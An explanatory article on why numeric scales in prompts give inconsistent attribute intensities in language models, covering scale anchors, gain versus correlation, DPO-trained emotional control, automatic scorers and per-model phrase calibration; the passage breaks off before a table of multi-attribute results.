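# Why numerical scales in prompts give inconsistent intensities in large language models

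## What a number on a scale asks a language model to do

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Users direct it with a prompt, the instruction or question they type. Many prompts contain a numerical scale. A user may ask for an email written at formality 2 out of 7, or ask the model to rate the formality of a finished email from 1 to 7. Although the number looks like a precise instruction or measurement, the results often shift when nothing relevant has changed, and they often don't match what human readers perceive.

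### Writing to a number, and scoring with one

A number in a prompt can tell a language model how strongly its text should show an attribute. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives an example of a line placed before the writing task: "Apply the following writing style settings: formality: 2/7". A degree word such as "slightly" can take the number's place. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) defined this task in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* as replying to a given question so that the intensity of a given attribute is proportional to the control value. They used ten levels, 0 to 9, and tested anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness.

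Scoring is the reverse task, in which the model, called an LLM judge, reads a text and returns a number. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, gives the minimal prompt "Rate the familiarity with {Word} on a scale from 1 to 7", followed by a request for a number only. Social scientists now use the same kind of prompt to score political leaning, sentiment and abuse, for example by replacing the word with a comment and familiarity with toxicity.

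Checking the writing involves both uses, because someone has to score the text. The most direct way is to ask people. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had 190 participants rate model-written texts for six emotions, from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1, with ten people reading each text. The instructions emphasised the emotion the text conveyed rather than any the reader felt. The average of such ratings is the perceived intensity of the text. Collecting them takes a lot of time (Diallo and colleagues' participants needed about an hour each), so many studies use an automatic scorer instead, either an LLM judge or a smaller model trained on human ratings. The scorer's output is the measured intensity. Its accuracy depends on the scorer, and a scoring error can look exactly like an error in the writing.

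### How the model produces its answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

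Sampling means picking a token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as above. At 0.5 the share of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program comes to always pick the most likely token, so the same model with the same prompt should return the same string.

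At ordinary temperatures, a single request for anger at 7 can produce many different texts. Early sampling matters a great deal, because a mild first sentence becomes part of the context for everything after it. A score is usually only a token or two, and it is sampled too. The "7" in the prompt is more text that shifts the probabilities of the next token. Nothing in the generation procedure itself measures how angry the reply has become and stops at seven.

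### Why "7 out of 10" leaves so much open

Anger has no standard unit like the degree Celsius, and Zhou and colleagues call the lack of a standard for absolute intensity the key challenge in evaluating this kind of control. They therefore built a scale from comparisons. GPT-4 read pairs of sentences and picked the angrier one, and the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, turned the results into ratings. A sentence rated 100 points above another should be picked as angrier in 64% of comparisons between them. The researchers then looked through the sentences and chose which range of ratings to control for each attribute. On their anger scale, the lowest level is close to "Let's work on this issue together", level 5 to "I'm quite upset about this" and level 9 to "I won't tolerate this madness!"

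A team that reserved the top level for violent threats would have put "I won't tolerate this madness!" somewhere in the middle, and a prompt that gives only the number 9 doesn't specify which convention applies. The bottom of the scale is also ambiguous. In Diallo and colleagues' study, a Llama-3 8B variant's replies without emotional steering averaged 2.57 out of 7 for joy and 0.75 for disgust. Zero could therefore mean either "your normal tone" or "no trace of the emotion", and the gap between the two depends on the emotion.

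The usual remedy is to add scale anchors, which are descriptions attached to points on the scale, such as "10 means furious". *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* gives both a plain prompt and a fuller one whose scale runs from 10 ("very unfamiliar") to 70 ("very familiar"), with moderate familiarity at the midpoint. The paper also notes that the plain prompt doesn't specify whose familiarity to rate, which could be an adult native speaker's, a child's or a second-language learner's. For writing, *SAC* (2025), a framework for giving models personality traits at strengths from 1 to 5, attaches hand-picked adjectives to each level.

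Anchors narrow the request, but the numbers printed beside an anchor can change what it means, at least for people. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports an experiment in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered 0 to 10, 34% of respondents chose a value from 0 to 5, but when the same points were numbered −5 to +5, only 13% chose a value from −5 to 0. Schwarz and colleagues favour the explanation that a 0 beside "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success, while a −5 suggests outright failure.

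The effect does not always go in the same direction. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) asked people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When the question was about the impact on people in the world, 82% chose a point below the middle on the −5 to +5 scale, where those points had negative numbers, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale. The differences in average were small. The two experiments suggest that the numbering is not neutral, but that its effect on a new question is hard to predict.

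### Order without equal steps

Even with both ends fixed, the points in between may be unevenly spaced. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines the terms needed to describe this. An ordinal scale guarantees only order. Stevens's example is mineral hardness, where a higher number means only that the mineral is harder, so any relabelling that preserves the order works equally well. An interval scale also guarantees that equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and a formula x′ = ax + b converts one into the other. Neither has a true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

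The distinction determines which arithmetic is safe. Suppose one pair of texts scores 5 and 9 for anger and another pair scores 7 and 7. Both pairs average 7, but calling them equally angry on average assumes that the step from 5 to 7 is as large as the step from 7 to 9. Stevens wrote that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he did not want to outlaw them because they often lead to useful results. Statisticians have disputed his scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its modern users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. The narrower warning about unequal steps still holds despite this dispute, and Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, still treat the 1-to-5 questionnaire scale as ordinal for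 this reason.

A language model can space degree words very unevenly. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) reports how one model turned ten intensity words into numerical allocations. The words came out in roughly the right order, but they produced only five distinct typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50, and "moderately" gave 0.45, although it should have been higher than those four.

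### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers judge how well a model follows requested intensity levels by plotting the intensity of its texts against those levels and summarising the plot with one or more numbers.

- **Monotonicity** is whether a higher request always gives a stronger text. Its usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces all values by their ranks and equals 1 when the two orders agree completely.
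- **Linear correlation**, or Pearson's r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It equals 1 for any rising line, however shallow.
- **Gain** is the slope of that line, with request and result on the same scale. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, compute it for each prompt by least squares and average over prompts. With t for the request, a for the achieved intensity and bars for averages, the slope is Σ(t − t̄)(a − ā) / Σ(t − t̄)². A faithful model has a gain of 1, and a model that ignores the number has a gain of 0.
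- **Mean absolute error** is the average distance between request and result, in points on the scale.

Suppose a user requests anger at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and readers rate the six texts 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 and 6.0. The order is perfect, so Spearman's correlation is 1, and the points lie exactly on a line, so Pearson's correlation is also 1. But the ratings rise by only 2 points when the request rises by 10, a gain of 0.2 points per point requested. The six errors are 4.0, 2.4, 0.8, 0.8, 2.4 and 4.0, and their mean is 2.4 points. A model that ignored the number and always wrote at 5 would have a mean error of 3.0 points, so by this measure the perfectly correlated model is only slightly better.

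The table sets this invented case, labelled "compressed", beside three others with the same six requests.

| Pattern | Perceived intensities | Spearman | Pearson | Gain | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed | 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6, 6.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Late jump | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | undefined | 0 | 3.0 |

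Gain can also miss large errors. In the "late jump" row it is fairly high, at 0.86, although a request for 8 yields a 4. A model whose texts all came out two points too strong would have a gain of exactly 1. Gain should therefore be reported with an error measure, and it matters where on the scale the errors fall. In the compressed case they are small in the middle and large at the ends, which is why Kim and Khalid report the error separately for requests close to the extremes.

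*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) concludes that models realise assigned trait intensities effectively, based on Pearson correlations, generally above 0.85, between the assigned levels and the models' questionnaire scores. These correlations are good evidence that traits change in the requested direction, but they cannot establish by how much, because the compressed model above would also produce a perfect correlation. Kim and Khalid found such compression in practice when they requested levels of pleasantness from a specially trained Llama-3.1-8B, measuring a correlation of 0.94 but a gain of 0.26.

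### Repetition, context and human perception

"Inconsistent" can mean several things here, and each needs its own test. One meaning is that results vary when the same prompt is repeated. When a model scores the same text more than once, the agreement between its scores is its self-consistency. When it writes, the equivalent measure is how much the intensity varies between texts requested at the same level. Sampling alone can cause this variation, and averaging over several runs reduces it. However, stable results are only weak evidence of other kinds of consistency. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, each of the four weakest words produced 0.50 in all thirty of its runs at temperature zero, so the results were stable but did not distinguish between the words.

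A model can also give a text the same number every time under one prompt, but a different number when something irrelevant to the text changes, such as the order of the items, the other texts scored in the same batch or the format of the scale. The test is to hold the text and the model fixed and change one feature at a time. Jo and colleagues did this for the scale itself, comparing scores from pairs of scales that differed only in their range, in whether they included negative numbers, or in whether they allowed decimals. Repeating a single prompt would never reveal this dependence, because the order, batch and scale would be the same in every run.

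The remaining test is agreement with human readers. A model may rate a text 5 on every run and in every context while people rate it 8. If a scorer's errors are regular, score calibration can help by applying a correction fitted to texts with known human scores. A model that writes within a compressed range is harder to correct. Its user can learn to request 8 to get 5.6, but no request on the scale will produce a text that readers rate above 6. Human ratings are also somewhat noisy. Diallo and colleagues' readers agreed well but not completely, with reliability coefficients between 0.71 and 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

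## Writing to a requested number: the right direction, the wrong amount

Kim and Khalid tested a specially trained Llama-3.1-8B. Its output reliably moved in the requested direction (a correlation of 0.94), but only about a quarter as far as the user asked (a gain of 0.26). How far this result applies to an ordinary prompt depends on how they trained and measured the model.

### Training a model to hit an emotional target

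Kim and Khalid describe emotion with two numbers, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated it is), each ranging from −1 to +1 with 0 as neutral. Fury, for example, has low valence and high arousal. The prompt includes both numbers as a text tag, and the model should reply in a tone that matches them.

They trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts in which one is better than the other. For each prompt and target, the original model wrote several candidate replies, and an automatic scorer estimated the valence and arousal of each. The scorer was RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained on human ratings of sentences from the EmoBank collection, and it did not change during DPO. Whenever one candidate was closer to the target than another by more than a set margin, the two became a training pair, with the closer one preferred.

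DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the preferred reply and l is the other one. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model, respectively, give to a reply. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, 0.1 in this study. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the other one, with the original model as the baseline. The formula doesn't measure how far either reply is from the target, so if the target is +1, a pair scored 0.1 and 0.4 counts the same as a pair scored 0.6 and 0.9.

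To test the trained model, Kim and Khalid held one of the two numbers at 0 and varied the other from −1 to +1 over the same set of prompts. Arousal responded even less than valence, with a gain of 0.13. When they requested the maximum valence of +1, the replies had an average valence of about 0.19. For requests of 0.9 or more in either direction, the average valence error was 0.75. A model that always wrote at a valence of 0 would have missed those requests by 0.9 to 1, so the trained model did only a little better.

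As in the compressed example earlier, the correlation could be high despite the low gain because correlation ignores how widely the results are spread. For a straight-line fit, gain equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the results and divided by the spread of the requests. With a correlation of 0.94 and a gain of 0.26, the replies had only about 28% of the spread of the requests. Spearman's rank correlation was also fairly high, at 0.84. Kim and Khalid note that earlier work on emotional control mostly checked the direction of the change or its correlation with the target, and neither can reveal this failure.

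### Nothing extreme to prefer

Their explanation starts with the training targets, which came from EmoBank's own ratings. Most natural text is emotionally mild, so most targets were close to neutral, and the model was rarely trained on requests near −1 or +1.

When an extreme target did come up, the lack of extreme candidates probably mattered more. The original model wrote the candidates, and they were mild whatever the target was. Kim and Khalid found that the most extreme candidate for each prompt was, on average, about 0.22 from neutral for valence and 0.13 for arousal. Suppose the target is +1 and the candidates score −0.05, 0.1 and 0.22. DPO can favor the one at 0.22, but there is no candidate at 0.9 to favor, so the model learns to answer a request for 1 with something like 0.22. The trained model's average of 0.19 fits this account well. Training could in principle still carry the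 model past the best candidate it saw, because the loss rewards a difference between two replies.

A competing explanation is that the model interprets numbers written as text poorly. Kim and Khalid tested this by replacing the text tag with control tokens. A small network turned the two target numbers into between 1 and 16 artificial tokens, which correspond to no word and are learned during training. They measured the gain for the four-token version, which did best on ordinary targets. For valence it was 0.20, or 0.21 after some preliminary training on examples, compared with 0.26 for the text tag. Changing how the numbers were entered therefore didn't help, which suggests that the problem lies in the training pairs that both versions shared.

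If mild candidates cause the undershoot, more extreme ones should reduce it. Kim and Khalid first spread the training targets evenly over the whole range, which raised the valence gain to 0.33. Also sampling 16 candidates per target at a higher temperature (1.2) raised it to 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over three training runs. A request for +1 now gave about 0.38, and the average error at the extremes fell from 0.75 to 0.59. Accuracy on ordinary targets became slightly worse, with the average distance rising from 0.092 to 0.107. The same method gave a gain of 0.44 on Qwen3-8B, but they don't report that model's gain before the changes, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

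For example, given a headline about a Canadian breakthrough on autism and a valence target of 0.44, the original version called it "a very encouraging development", while the improved version began "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough". The scorer rated the first reply 0.23 and the second 0.37.

Arousal hardly improved. Its gain on Llama averaged 0.14 and varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Sampling at a higher temperature had not produced candidates with strong enough arousal, since the most extreme value per prompt still averaged only about 0.15. Qwen3-8B produced candidates with stronger arousal and reached a gain of 0.25. This supports the explanation that a lack of such candidates limits the gain, although the evidence comes from only two models.

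### How much of the shortfall comes from the scorer

Every intensity above comes from an automatic scorer, because Kim and Khalid had no human readers. Scorers of this type tend to give predictions too close to the average, because this reduces the expected squared error when the text is hard to judge. If a real change of one point changes the score by only k points, the measured gain is k times the true gain. With a k of 0.5, a model that faithfully followed the requested numbers would look half as responsive as it is.

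A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On EmoBank sentences reserved for checking, the scorer's concordance with human ratings was 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 means the scores match exactly. For an idealised scorer that minimises squared error, a concordance of c implies k = c / (2 − c), which gives 0.65 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. Dividing the measured gains by these values gives estimated true gains of about 0.4 for valence and 0.35 for arousal. On these assumptions, the model still undershoots badly, but much of the apparent difference between valence and arousal disappears. The real scorer may not behave like the idealised one, especially on replies that differ from EmoBank's sentences.

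The autism example raises the same suspicion. Many readers would probably call the reply "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough" strongly positive, yet the scorer gave it only 0.37. It is hard to imagine a natural reply to a news headline that would score 1.

Kim and Khalid repeated the measurements with a second scorer, built on the DeBERTa model, and found the same undershoot, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one scorer. But both scorers depend on the same collection of ratings, so they could easily shrink their predictions in the same way. We can be fairly confident that the undershoot exists, but its exact size will remain uncertain until people rate the texts.

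### Plain prompts fall short too

Most users give their number to a model that was not specially trained to follow it, so the DPO explanation does not automatically apply to them. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* provides the closest test of this case. Its baseline put lines such as "formality: 2/7" before 100 real writing prompts and gave them to an unmodified Qwen3-8B. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, then rated the strength of each requested attribute from 1 to 7. Across 35 style attributes, the judged intensity rose by 0.31 points for each additional point requested, so going from 1 to 7 raised it by less than two points. When the prompt requested only one attribute, the increase was 0.45 points for each additional point requested.

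DPO alone therefore doesn't explain the undershoot. The evidence on human perception is again thin. Three of the researchers rated 126 of the texts, and their agreement with GPT-5-mini, the LLM judge used in this check, was moderate, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The average slope was 0.32 with GPT-5-mini as the judge, almost the same as with GPT-5.4.

DPO training may even have brought the model closer to its targets than prompting did. *VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) introduced the training method that the undershoot study later examined. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced the average distance to the emotional target by 33% compared with an instruction in the system prompt, and by 25% compared with a prompt containing examples. But a smaller distance doesn't imply a higher gain, because when most targets are mild, a model can get closer to them just by toning its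 replies down.

Replies also tend toward the middle of the scale when the prompt gives intensity in words. *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with 1.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each model played a character, such as a 17-year-old Spanish woman called Ana. The prompt described the character's mood with one of five phrases for valence, from "very negative (unpleasant)" to "very positive (pleasant)", and one of five for arousal. The researchers used phrases because they believed models cannot turn arbitrary valence and arousal numbers into emotional text, but they report no comparison with digits. A scripted partner gave each character neutral lines, and an automatic scorer rated the replies.

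The models differed greatly even in how well they matched the order of the requested values. Without examples in the prompt, the rank correlation between requested and measured emotion, averaged over valence and arousal, ranged from 0.00 for Orca2 7B to 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B followed valence well (0.78) but arousal poorly (0.17). Overall, replies tended to be more pleasant and less aroused than requested.

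Fazzi and colleagues then let copies of the four best models talk to each other for 20 rounds. When they requested negative moods, the replies were often more than two points too positive on the five-point scale, and when they requested high arousal, the replies were up to one point too low. The speakers' moods also converged as the conversation went on. When one Llama 3 character was supposed to be happy and excited and the other unhappy and excited, the difference in their valence shrank from 2.0 points in the first exchange to 0.2 in the last. With Mistral, it fell only from 1.9 to 1.4. These averages come from only ten conversations per pairing, but they suggest that a level requested once, at the start, can fade as the other speaker's tone fills more of the context.

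The automatic scorer is also a weakness here. Fazzi and colleagues report that its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.59 for valence and 0.72 for arousal, so some of the apparent pull toward neutral could come from the scorer rating text too close to neutral. That probably doesn't fully explain an error of two points on a five-point scale.

### Which levels a prompt can reach

A user who knows that a model undershoots can compensate by asking for more, but only if some request produces the level they want. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether such a request exists, using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems. They start from one opening of a conversation, try many requests, and record every level of the attribute that the model produces. Those levels are reachable from that opening. The controllable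 set contains the levels reachable from nearly every opening (at least 90% of openings in their experiments). If this set covers the whole scale, the model is fully controllable.

The definition doesn't require the request to match the result. A model that always wrote at 0.3 when asked for 0.9, and at 0.9 when asked for 0.3, could still be fully controllable, because some request leads to each level. Accurate control therefore requires more than full controllability, and Cheng and colleagues report the average error separately.

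Because the method relies on sampling, they worked out how many replies it needs. They divide a scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins and ignore any bin that receives less than 5% of the replies. The chance that m replies all miss a given remaining bin is at most 0.95 to the power of m, so the chance of missing at least one of the ten is at most ten times that. This upper bound falls below 5% at 104 replies. In a check with Gemma3-4B, about 40 would have been enough, so the rule is conservative.

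Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, to write stories with a formality between 0 and 1, given in the prompt as a percentage. An automatic scorer rated each story's formality. The model then received feedback on how far the story was from the target and tried again, for up to five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models became fully controllable, and all three tended to write formal text.

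The researchers then added five examples to the first prompt, for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% formality. The example for 0% was "hey man how's it goin" and the one for 100% was "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace." Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B's median error fell to 0.09. For Qwen and Gemma, five examples with a single attempt made more of the scale reachable than five turns of feedback without examples, but for SmolLM the feedback helped more.

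The examples may have worked partly by giving the model a scale to copy, since each of the five sentences had a percentage attached. In sample conversations, Qwen3-4B typically took the example closest to the requested level and changed a few words, which supports this reading. When asked for 25.65%, it changed the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", to "wow i'm so tired of this weather". This doesn't show that the model would place a very different kind of text, such as a contract or an apology, at the right level.

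Cheng and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples. The controllable set kept growing with size, but the match between request and result improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14B model does respond to the number, since its results correlate with the requests, but its average error was still about 0.25. The researchers compare this with 0.33, the expected error of a model that produced formality at random. However, a model that ignored the request and always wrote at 0.5 would have an average error of exactly 0.25.

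The same family of small models can follow numbers much more closely when the number counts something. Cheng and colleagues asked for strings of 1 to 10 characters, again with five examples, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B mostly produced strings at or near the requested length. Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered 80% of the range. A request for seven characters has one correct interpretation, unlike a request for a seven on an intensity scale.

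A clear definition is not enough, however. The researchers also asked for sentences with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, which is just as easy to calculate. They could steer Gemma3-4B to 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B to 18% and Qwen3-4B to only 7%. Qwen often wrote stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. An average depends on every word in the sentence, including words the model hasn't written yet, so it is much harder to plan for than a short string.

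### Correcting the model after it misses

In the formality experiment, when a text missed the requested level, the model received feedback that gave the requested level, the level the scorer had measured, and whether the text was too formal or too informal. The replies often overshot the target, though Cheng and colleagues had expected them to settle on it. The overshooting was more visible for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B when the prompt contained examples.

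Correction worked in some conversations and not in others. When Qwen3-4B's sentence about the weather scored 12% against a target of 25.65%, one correction brought it to 25.24%. With a target of 76.19%, one correction moved the score from 64.04% to 76.31%. But with a target of 96.31%, the first reply scored 99.72%, and four corrections left the score about three points too high. The model kept telling the reader to "proceed to the designated location", first "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", and finally "at once" again. Cheng and colleagues don't establish why the overshoot happens. One likely reason is that the feedback gives a direction and a distance in the scorer's units, but the model can't check how much a change of wording will move the score.

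No published test from 2026 seems to measure how well the largest frontier models follow plain numeric requests for emotion or tone. The closest evidence is about reading difficulty and comes from lighter commercial models. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) requested passages at five difficulty levels, each corresponding to a range of US school grades, and calculated the actual grade by averaging four readability formulas. With 38 passages per model, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-flash each landed in the requested range 31.6% of the time, and grok-4.1-fast did so 21.1% of the time.

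These models changed the difficulty of their texts in the right direction but by too much, at least as the formulas measure it. Their texts were 1.7 to 3.2 grades too easy at the two easiest levels and 8.6 to 11.6 grades too hard at the two hardest. From the easiest level to the hardest, the middle of the requested range rises by 10 grades, but the texts rose by between 20 and 25, a gain of 2 or more. Numeric prompts therefore don't always produce undershoot.

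Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues also built a correction loop that worked much better than verbal feedback did in the formality experiment. A conventional program calculates the passage's grade and decides whether it needs simpler or harder words, different sentence structures, or both. The language model makes only that edit. The program then recalculates the grade and keeps the new version only if the grade is in the requested range or closer to the middle of it than before, and if the text still contains enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. With this loop, gpt-5-mini hit the requested range in 92.5% of cases and grok-4.1-fast in 98.8%, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

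The comparison with single prompts is imperfect because the loop started from existing passages rather than from nothing. A more basic limitation is that the program uses the same formulas to guide the edits and to judge success. The formulas measure features such as sentence length and word complexity, so a passage can satisfy them without being easier to understand. Anger and warmth have no such formula, so a similar loop for tone would need an automatic scorer. The loop would then push each text toward whatever that scorer rated a 7, whether or not readers agreed.

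## Why the same level gives different strengths across models, attributes and combinations

A phrase that produces the right intensity in one model may produce the wrong one in another. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the comparison-based ratings described earlier and found differences large enough to affect anyone who moves a prompt between models.

### Measuring intensity by comparison

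The ratings come from GPT-4's choices between pairs of texts. In the standard form of Elo, the chance that the judge picks text A over text B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.56), which is the 64% given earlier. In the usual procedure, a text gains points when it wins a comparison, and gains more if it was expected to lose. The ratings settle when the predicted win rates match the actual ones.

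Neighbouring levels on the anger scale are about 140 points apart. GPT-4 should therefore pick the higher of two neighbouring levels only about 69% of the time, but it should almost never confuse level 0 with level 9, which are nearly 1,300 points apart.

Reliable ratings normally require many comparisons per text. To reduce that number, Zhou and colleagues first rated a library of 300 sentences thoroughly and then compared each new sentence only with library sentences of similar rating. In a simulation, this took as few as a third of the comparisons that other strategies required. They measured conciseness by counting words, which required no judge.

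Human annotators also compared pairs of sentences with different rating gaps and chose the more intense one in each pair. The share who chose the higher-rated sentence closely followed the Elo formula over a wide range of gaps. The match was worse when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 ranks texts in roughly the order people would, but weaker evidence about the spacing between them. Equal Elo steps mean that a judge can tell the texts in each pair apart equally easily, but a 140-point step between two calm sentences may not feel like the same increase in anger as one between two furious sentences.

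### Each model needs its own phrases

The prompts in this experiment asked for a three-sentence reply in a tone or style described by a phrase, and contained no digits. Each attribute had 20 candidate phrases. Those for anger ranged from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid, maximum anger". Each model answered a set of sample questions with every candidate. The researchers then chose the ten phrases that best produced levels 0 to 9 in that model, based on the average error and the variation between replies, with a penalty for irrelevant answers.

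The best phrase for a level could differ greatly between models. For formality level 3, it was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4, second from the bottom of the list of candidates, and "neutral" for Llama-2-70B, which is seventh. GPT-4 apparently wrote so formally that only a request for something close to rudeness brought it down to level 3. The order of the best phrases also sometimes differed between models.

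Zhou and colleagues tested prompts that ignore these differences. In one test, they chose the phrases for each model using only results from the other five. In another, they used the same ten degree words for every attribute, from "extremely not" through "a little bit" to "extremely". The table gives the average error for two of the models.

| Model and attribute | Phrases chosen on this model | Phrases chosen on other models | Same degree words for all attributes |
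|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4, formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4, conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |
| Llama-2-70B, anger | 1.50 | 1.49 | 2.02 |
| Llama-2-70B, happiness | 0.66 | 0.96 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2-70B, formality | 1.21 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Llama-2-70B, understandability | 0.70 | 2.68 | 1.84 |
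| Llama-2-70B, conciseness | 0.73 | 0.90 | 3.07 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for these errors, but their size suggests steps on the ten-level scale. If so, a model that always wrote at 4.5, whatever level was requested, would have an average error of 2.5. GPT-4 did far better than this baseline on every attribute when it used its own phrases. With phrases from other models, its error for understandability rose to 2.30, hardly better than the baseline, and Llama-2-70B did slightly worse than the baseline.

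How much borrowing phrases hurt depended on the attribute. It made no difference for anger in Llama's output, probably because even the phrases chosen for that case worked poorly. The shared degree words did badly almost everywhere, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because half of them were awkward negations such as "somewhat not", and the researchers could not pick the best ten from a longer list as they did with the tailored phrases.

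Even a well-chosen phrase controls only the average intensity. When GPT-4 answered different questions with the same anger phrase in the prompt, the intensity of its replies had a standard deviation of about one level. If this variation is roughly normal and the averages for neighbouring levels are one level apart, a reply requested at the higher level will be weaker than one requested at the lower level about a quarter of the time. Some of the variation may be noise in the ratings.

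Model size doesn't explain the differences between models. In Zhou and colleagues' figures for Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the error doesn't fall steadily with size for any of the five attributes. For anger, it rises from 0.63 to 0.72 to 1.50. For understandability, it rises from 1.55 to 1.63 and then drops to 0.70. These figures don't support Zhou and colleagues' statement that the error falls steadily with size, or their conclusion that larger models may control intensity less well. The statement also contradicts the conclusion, because a falling error would mean better control.

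These models are all old now, so the particular phrases are of little use. You can still apply the procedure to any model by trying many phrases, measuring the intensity each one produces, and keeping the ones that give the levels you want.

### The same word in a different situation

A phrase that works in one prompt may also fail in another prompt to the same model. Norman Cliff's 1959 survey, cited in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, found that for people, adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. The paper's own experiments found nothing so stable in Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told the current share of time given to a task and asked to increase it.

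When the starting share was 0 or 5%, stronger words produced a share about 40 percentage points higher than weaker words did. At a starting share of 50%, the gap was 5 points. At 75%, all ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", led to the same share of 80%. At 89%, the model replied in text without changing the allocation in 121 of 300 runs at temperature zero.

Some of this makes sense, since a share of 75% can't rise by 40 points. But that limit doesn't explain why "slightly" and "drastically" gave the same result when the share could still rise by 25 points. A request to make a draft "much angrier" may run into the same problem if the draft is already furious, but the experiment measured allocations, so it can't show that this happens with text.

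### Two levels in one prompt

Real requests often set several levels at once, such as an email that should be very polite and slightly funny. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested how well models follow one level when the prompt also sets another. They used three pairs of attributes: humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They paired attributes that readers can easily tell apart, so that a user could reasonably want a high level of one and a low level of the other.

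Here the prompts did contain digits, typically in a line such as "Desired Concept Level: 1/4", followed by an explanation that 0/4 means no presence of the attribute and 4/4 means maximal presence. The prompts didn't describe levels 1, 2 and 3. The models argued for a claim, continued a short story, or turned structured data (such as a basketball player's name and team) into a sentence. Each task had 75 inputs.

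For each input, a model wrote five texts, one per level. GPT-4.1 compared every pair in both orders and picked the text that showed more of the attribute. Labroo and colleagues added up these choices to rank the texts, then compared the ranking with the requested order using Spearman's correlation. For five texts this is 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences between requested and actual ranks. If only two neighbouring texts are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. A correlation of 0.3 can mean that the text requested at level 0 came out second strongest.

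The table gives the average correlations for stories. In each cell, the first number is for a prompt with one attribute, and the second is for a prompt that also sets the other attribute of the pair to a random level.

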